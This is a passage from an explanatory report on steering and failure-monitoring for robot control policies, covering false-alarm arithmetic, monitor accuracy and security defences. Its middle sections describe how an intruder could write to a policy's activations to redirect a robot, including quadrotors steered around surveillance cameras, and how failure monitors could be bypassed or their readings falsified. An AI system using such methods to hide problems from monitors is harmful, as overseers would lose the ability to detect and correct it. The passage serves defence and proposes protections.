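More than half of the runs in this dataset failed, so most alarms were correct, but on a more reliable robot most would be false. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs and its monitor performs at the new-task rates in the 20% row. The monitor would give a timely warning in 18 or 19 of the failures and a false alarm in about 147 of the 950 successes. That is about eight false alarms for every timely warning.

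The benefit of steering at every alarm then depends on how often unnecessary edits spoil a run. If steering rescued 59% of the failures caught in time, the same share as in the navigation trials, it would save 11 runs. It would lose just as many if it spoiled 7.5% of the runs with false alarms. The navigation study did not measure how often steering spoils a good run, because the operator never steered a robot that was doing well.

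The operator also has to know which edit to use. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. On new simulated tasks, it chose the correct type from seven options 20–26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The correct type was among its top three predictions 56–60% of the time.

Changes in a robot's surroundings can also make a monitor less reliable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) retrained and recalibrated the SAFE monitor using altered scenes and reworded instructions. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. On a physical arm controlled by π0, the average score over nine alarm settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the retrained monitor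 scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

### Who else can write to the policy

An intruder with write access can use the same method an operator uses to correct a policy. The controller that made a robot choose the banana every time accepts any target range, so an intruder could set one that favours the fork. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test this, and edits do not always work equally well in both directions. But the unsteered robot already chose the fork in 48% of runs, so it had no strong tendency to avoid the fork.

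Anyone who can write to a running policy's activations can probably overwrite its motor commands too, and could crash the robot that way. Steering would still give an intruder the use of the policy's own skills, without having to work out how to grasp or fly. The result may also be harder to notice, as with the quadrotors that Das and colleagues steered around surveillance cameras.

An intruder who already controls the computer could add new steering controls, so removing the operator's would not stop them. The operator's controls matter more when they are available over a network or to many employees, because they then give write access to people who would otherwise have none.

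The owner can reduce this risk by separating permission to read activations from permission to write them. Failure monitors need only read permission. Operators could choose from a short list of tested edits, each with a fixed strength and an automatic time limit, instead of supplying their own vectors. Limiting only the size of edits would be a much weaker protection, because RoboIRS had large effects with vectors at most a fifth as long as h.

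Integrity checks should cover the steering vectors, the observer, the target ranges and the software that runs the network, as well as the weights. A common check computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so their hash would still match. Even if a check covers all of these components at start-up, it cannot detect a later change in the computer's memory.

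A second computer could detect such changes by recomputing a sample of decisions from the recorded images, instructions and random numbers, applying only the authorised edits. If its actions differed from the robot's by more than rounding error, something other than those edits must have changed the robot's actions. This check would not detect an adversarial patch in front of the camera, because both computers would process the same misleading image.

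Failure monitors offer limited protection against an intruder. If the intruder edits a layer after the one the monitor reads, the monitor's reading stays the same until the robot's changed behaviour affects what the camera sees. An intruder could also falsify the reading. In the earlier example, writing to h₁ changed the probe's output without changing the arm's speed, so such a unit would be well suited to hiding a problem.

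### Stops that do not depend on the network

An emergency stop that cuts motor power or applies brakes through a separate circuit works regardless of what the network computes. It can bring the robot to only one state, standstill, but can do so from a wide range of states. The stop signal must not pass through the computer that runs the policy, or an intruder there could block it. The robot also needs time and space to stop. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second travels another 10 cm before stopping.

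Stopping is not safe for every machine. A quadrotor falls if its motors stop, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision. These machines need a backup controller that can land the quadrotor or bring the car to the roadside. It should run on separate hardware and be simple enough for its developers to test much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

Independent limits on speed, force and position can prevent some accidents even if nobody predicted them. They work for the same reason that clipping motor commands worked in the lifting test. Neither method stops harmful actions that stay within the limits, such as a robot putting a fork in a blender slowly, gently and within its permitted area.

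For mistakes of this kind, a person or a monitor still has to recognise the problem, but the response can be a pause instead of an edit. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated this on a few tasks by pausing the policy at an alarm, moving the robot's hand toward the right place and letting the policy resume. They showed individual successes but did not measure how often the corrections helped. A pause is also a less disruptive response to a false alarm. In the example of 1,000 runs, stopping for ten seconds at each of the 147 false alarms would take about 25 minutes in total, and a robot that was working properly could usually carry on afterwards.
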